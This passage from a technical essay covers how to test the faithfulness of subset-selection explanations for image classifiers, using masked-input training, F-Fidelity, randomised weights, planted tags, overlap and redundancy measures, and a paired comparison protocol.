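This matters for subset selection because SMDL's heat-map regions consist of scattered patches, while superpixels are connected. A removal test could favour one partition solely because of the shape of its regions. Two orderings of the same superpixels are easier to compare, although one may still remove a solid block and the other scattered pieces.

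### Making masked images familiar

Another approach is to train the network on masked inputs from the start. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue for this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, using text classifiers. They accept that, for a single trained network, any change in output must come from the replaced features, since nothing else differs. But they object that the network was not trained to handle such inputs, so its response depends partly on its random starting weights, which people do not expect an explanation to reflect.

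In their procedure, every training batch also contains a copy of each text with the same label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the words. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) later reported a similar method with no loss of performance on 16 datasets.

Unfamiliar inputs can also inflate a faithfulness score. On a dataset of sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues used random search to find words that alone would preserve the network's confidence. Compared with the full text, the selected words raised the standard network's confidence by 1.5 points on average, while confidence fell by 15.4 points for the network trained on masked text. They conclude that a search can more easily push a network to extreme confidence when the masked inputs are unfamiliar. Insertion AUC probably has the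 same weakness, but they did not test images.

This training suits a developer who has not yet trained the network. An engineer explaining a deployed network also needs to explain any odd reactions it has to black patches.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, keep the original network for producing explanations and fine-tune a copy for evaluating them. The copy trains on images from which random masks remove up to a fraction $\beta$ of the pixels or patches. The test then removes a random share $\alpha$ of the $s$ most important elements, but never more than the copy met in training. With $n$ elements in total, the share is

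$$\alpha'=\min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

For a ten-region explanation of a photograph with 25 regions, $\alpha=0.8$ would remove eight regions. If $\beta=0.2$, the test can remove at most five of the 25 regions, so $\alpha'$ is 0.5. A second version of the test removes unimportant elements under the same limit.

To check the test itself, Zheng and colleagues replaced increasing proportions of each heat map with noise, so they knew which explanations should rank higher. The table shows how well four tests recovered that order when they removed important pixels. A value of −1 is perfect, and +1 means the test reversed the order. "Plain removal" uses the original network, and "random removal" is F-Fidelity's predecessor, which lacks the fine-tuned copy and the limit.

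| Heat map, dataset | Plain removal | ROAR | Random removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared SmoothGrad, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Squared SmoothGrad, TinyImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, TinyImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity is never worse than the others, but random removal does equally well in three of the four cases without fine-tuning. The test that removes unimportant pixels recovers the order perfectly with all four methods. The difficulty on these images therefore comes mainly from removing important pixels, which the deletion measure also does.

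Like ROAR, F-Fidelity scores a different network from the one being explained, and Hase and colleagues object to this practice. Fine-tuning probably changes a network less than training from scratch does, and one could at least check how often the two networks predict the same class on the unfamiliar photographs. The fine-tuning images should all come from the original training set, so that the fine-tuned copy adapts to masks but not to peppers or distorted birds.

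### Checks with a known answer

Some tests don't need to infer faithfulness from masked images, because the experimenter knows in advance how the explanation should behave.

#### Random weights

Hooker and colleagues mention sanity checks by Adebayo and colleagues that randomise a network's weights or its training labels and measure how much the explanation changes. If a bird classifier with random weights gets the same explanation as the trained one, the explanation cannot depend on anything the network learned. Gupta and colleagues cite this work but do not report running these checks.

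For a subset search, one would run the complete search on both networks with the same photograph, superpixels and target class. Two random selections of five regions out of 25 share one region on average, so an overlap far above that would be suspicious. Passing the check is only weak evidence of faithfulness, because any search that depends on the network's output will probably select different regions when that output changes.

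The check may be more informative when applied to the confidence score alone. One could give the trained network and the random one the same masked images, compute the gradient descriptors for each network, and compare how the resulting confidence scores rank the candidates. Similar rankings would suggest that the score mostly measures the shape or brightness of the visible area.

#### Planted evidence

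Hooker and colleagues used artificial data in which they knew which features were informative, and the same idea works with photographs. One could paste a small coloured tag into every CUB training photograph, with a different colour for each of ten groups of species, and train a network to predict the group. The network would probably rely on the tag, because it is much easier to learn than the birds.

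The experimenter has to confirm that the network uses the tag by swapping tags between photographs. If a photograph of a gull gets a duck's tag and the prediction changes from gull to duck, the network is using the tag. A faithful explanation should then select the region with the tag first. With 25 regions, random selection would do so 4 per cent of the time.

This test also works on unfamiliar images. If changing the tag on a pepper changes the prediction, the tag should still come first in the explanation. The network may not use the tag on peppers, so the experimenter must repeat the swap there and count only the images where the prediction changes with the tag.

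Adding a second, identical tag elsewhere in the image would test for redundancy. If either tag alone is enough, a compact explanation should contain only one of them near the top, while an explanation meant to list all the evidence should contain both.

#### A known shortcut

Tags are artificial, and a search may isolate them unusually easily. A more realistic test uses two networks. The first trains on photographs in which gulls always appear above water and ducks always appear on grass, and the second trains on the same birds with shuffled backgrounds. Swapping backgrounds in new photographs shows whether the first network relies on the background and the second on the bird.

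Both networks then classify the same photograph of a gull above the sea. A faithful method should select the water for the first network and the gull for the second. A method that selects the gull both times would miss the first network's reliance on the water. The test can be repeated with blurred or noisy photographs, as long as swapping the background still affects the networks' predictions as expected.

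### Measuring instability and redundancy

Stability and redundancy, which Gupta and colleagues claim to improve without measuring them, both have direct tests.

#### Overlap between selections

Bhatt and colleagues define the sensitivity of an explanation as its average or maximum distance from the explanations of nearby inputs with the same prediction. A simple distance between two lists of regions is one minus the intersection over union (IoU) of their first $k$ regions. If the image was flipped or rotated, the regions must first be mapped back to their original positions, because Jiao and colleagues require an explanation to move with the image.

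Suppose the search selects regions 3, 7, 8, 12 and 14 out of 25 on the clean photograph.

| Change | First five regions | Shared | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight image noise | 3, 7, 8, 12, 19 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Rotation by 5 degrees, mapped back | 3, 7, 9, 12, 20 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Slight weight noise | 3, 7, 8, 12, 14 | 5 | 1.00 |

The average IoU is 0.70, so the average sensitivity is 0.30. The maximum sensitivity is 0.57. Two random selections of this size would have an average IoU of 0.12. Rescaling so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1 gives (0.70 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12) = 0.66. This rescaling matters most when two methods select different numbers of regions.

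Different partitions have no regions in common, so one has to compare the pixels that the selections cover. If a SLICO selection covers 10,000 pixels, a SEEDS selection covers 9,000 and they share 6,000, the IoU is 6,000/13,000, or 0.46. In a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, two random areas of those sizes would have an IoU of about 0.10.

Low overlap can result from a change in either the search or the network. Swapping the old and new regions, as described earlier, can help determine which one changed. Adding noise to the weights requires the same care, because a noisy copy of the network may rely on different evidence even if its prediction is unchanged.

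#### Regions that add nothing

Redundancy can be measured as the share of selected regions that can be dropped without lowering the target score by more than a small tolerance. The regions must be dropped one after another, without restoring earlier ones, because testing each separately can count both of two duplicates as redundant even when one is needed.

In this example, the selection contains the left half of the water, the right half of the water and the gull's head, and we allow the target probability to fall by up to 3 per cent of its starting value.

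| Regions kept | Target probability | Above the limit of 0.776? |
|---|---|---|
| Left water, right water, head | 0.80 | Yes |
| Left water, head | 0.79 | Yes |
| Right water, head | 0.78 | Yes |
| Left water, right water | 0.56 | No |
| Head | 0.24 | No |

Each half of the water seems unnecessary when tested separately, which would make the redundancy 2/3. But dropping both halves leaves only the head, with a probability of 0.24. The sequential test drops the right half, after which nothing else can be dropped, so it returns 1/3. For a selection of five regions, the test needs at most 15 masked images.

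The tolerance should be relative because confidence varies between datasets. A fall of 0.02 is minor if the selection's confidence starts at 0.80 but large if it starts at 0.10. The result also depends on the fill. The test counts duplicates as waste, so it suits a claim about compactness, like the one Gupta and colleagues make.

### A protocol for comparing two searches

The following steps would test the uncertainty-guided method against SMDL, and most of them apply to any pair of subset searches.

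1. **Fix the target.** Use the class that the unmodified network predicts for the complete image, and keep it for every masked version and both methods. For a detector, fix the target box as well. For distorted photographs, report separately the cases in which the distortion changed the prediction.

2. **Describe the network on each dataset.** Report its accuracy, where correct labels exist, and its average target probability. Give the insertion and deletion scores both raw and divided by the full-image probability.

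3. **Keep the partition constant.** Both searches should order the same regions of the same photograph. Results for SEEDS and SLICO belong in separate comparisons.

4. **Search with one fill and score with another.** Because the fill affects faithfulness scores, as *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) also stresses, one could search with black and score with ROAD's fill, then do the reverse. An advantage that appears only when the two fills match probably comes from the network's reaction to that fill.

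5. **Include simple controls.** A random order is essential, since *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021) found that random maps outscored some real attribution methods on certain versions of the AUC measure. An order that starts at the centre of the image and works outwards is a harder control, because photographers tend to put birds in the middle. Hase and colleagues suggest a third control. With the number of model runs held equal, only one of the methods they tested consistently beat random search, so a greedy search should also have to beat the best of many random selections.

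6. **Compare the methods image by image.** Subtract one method's score from the other's for each photograph, and report a 95 per cent interval for the average difference. For a method that uses random noise, first average several runs on each photograph.

Pairing the scores by photograph makes a large difference because some photographs are much easier to explain than others. Suppose SMDL scores 0.80, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 on four photographs, and the new method scores 0.82, 0.58, 0.31 and 0.17. The average gain is 0.02. If we treat the scores as two unrelated groups, the standard error is 0.20, which is too large to distinguish the gain from chance. The paired differences have a standard error of 0.004, which gives a 95 per cent interval from 0.007 to 0.033.

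Real differences will vary more than this. With the standard deviation of 0.15 assumed earlier, an interval of ±0.01 requires about 860 photographs per dataset.

### What would count against uncertainty guidance?

The planted tags could provide the strongest evidence against uncertainty guidance. The gradient-based score lowers the confidence of masked images whose gradients are unusual compared with the training data, but the evidence behind a strange prediction may itself be unusual. If a pepper's tag determines the prediction, but the search selects the tag first less often with the confidence score than without it, the guidance is steering the explanation away from what the network uses, even if insertion AUC rises.

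The insertion gains would also lose most of their value if they disappeared when a different fill was used for scoring, or if shuffled confidence scores produced equal gains. A paired interval that includes zero would count against the method only if it were narrow enough to rule out a useful gain, such as the 0.03 to 0.06 reported on NABirds.

The claim of better stability would fail if the method's chance-corrected overlap were no higher than SMDL's on photographs where the network still relied on the same evidence. The claim of compactness would fail if the sequential test could drop as large a share of the method's selected regions as of SMDL's. Either could happen even if insertion improved. The method would then be better at finding sufficient regions but would not have fixed both problems it was designed for.
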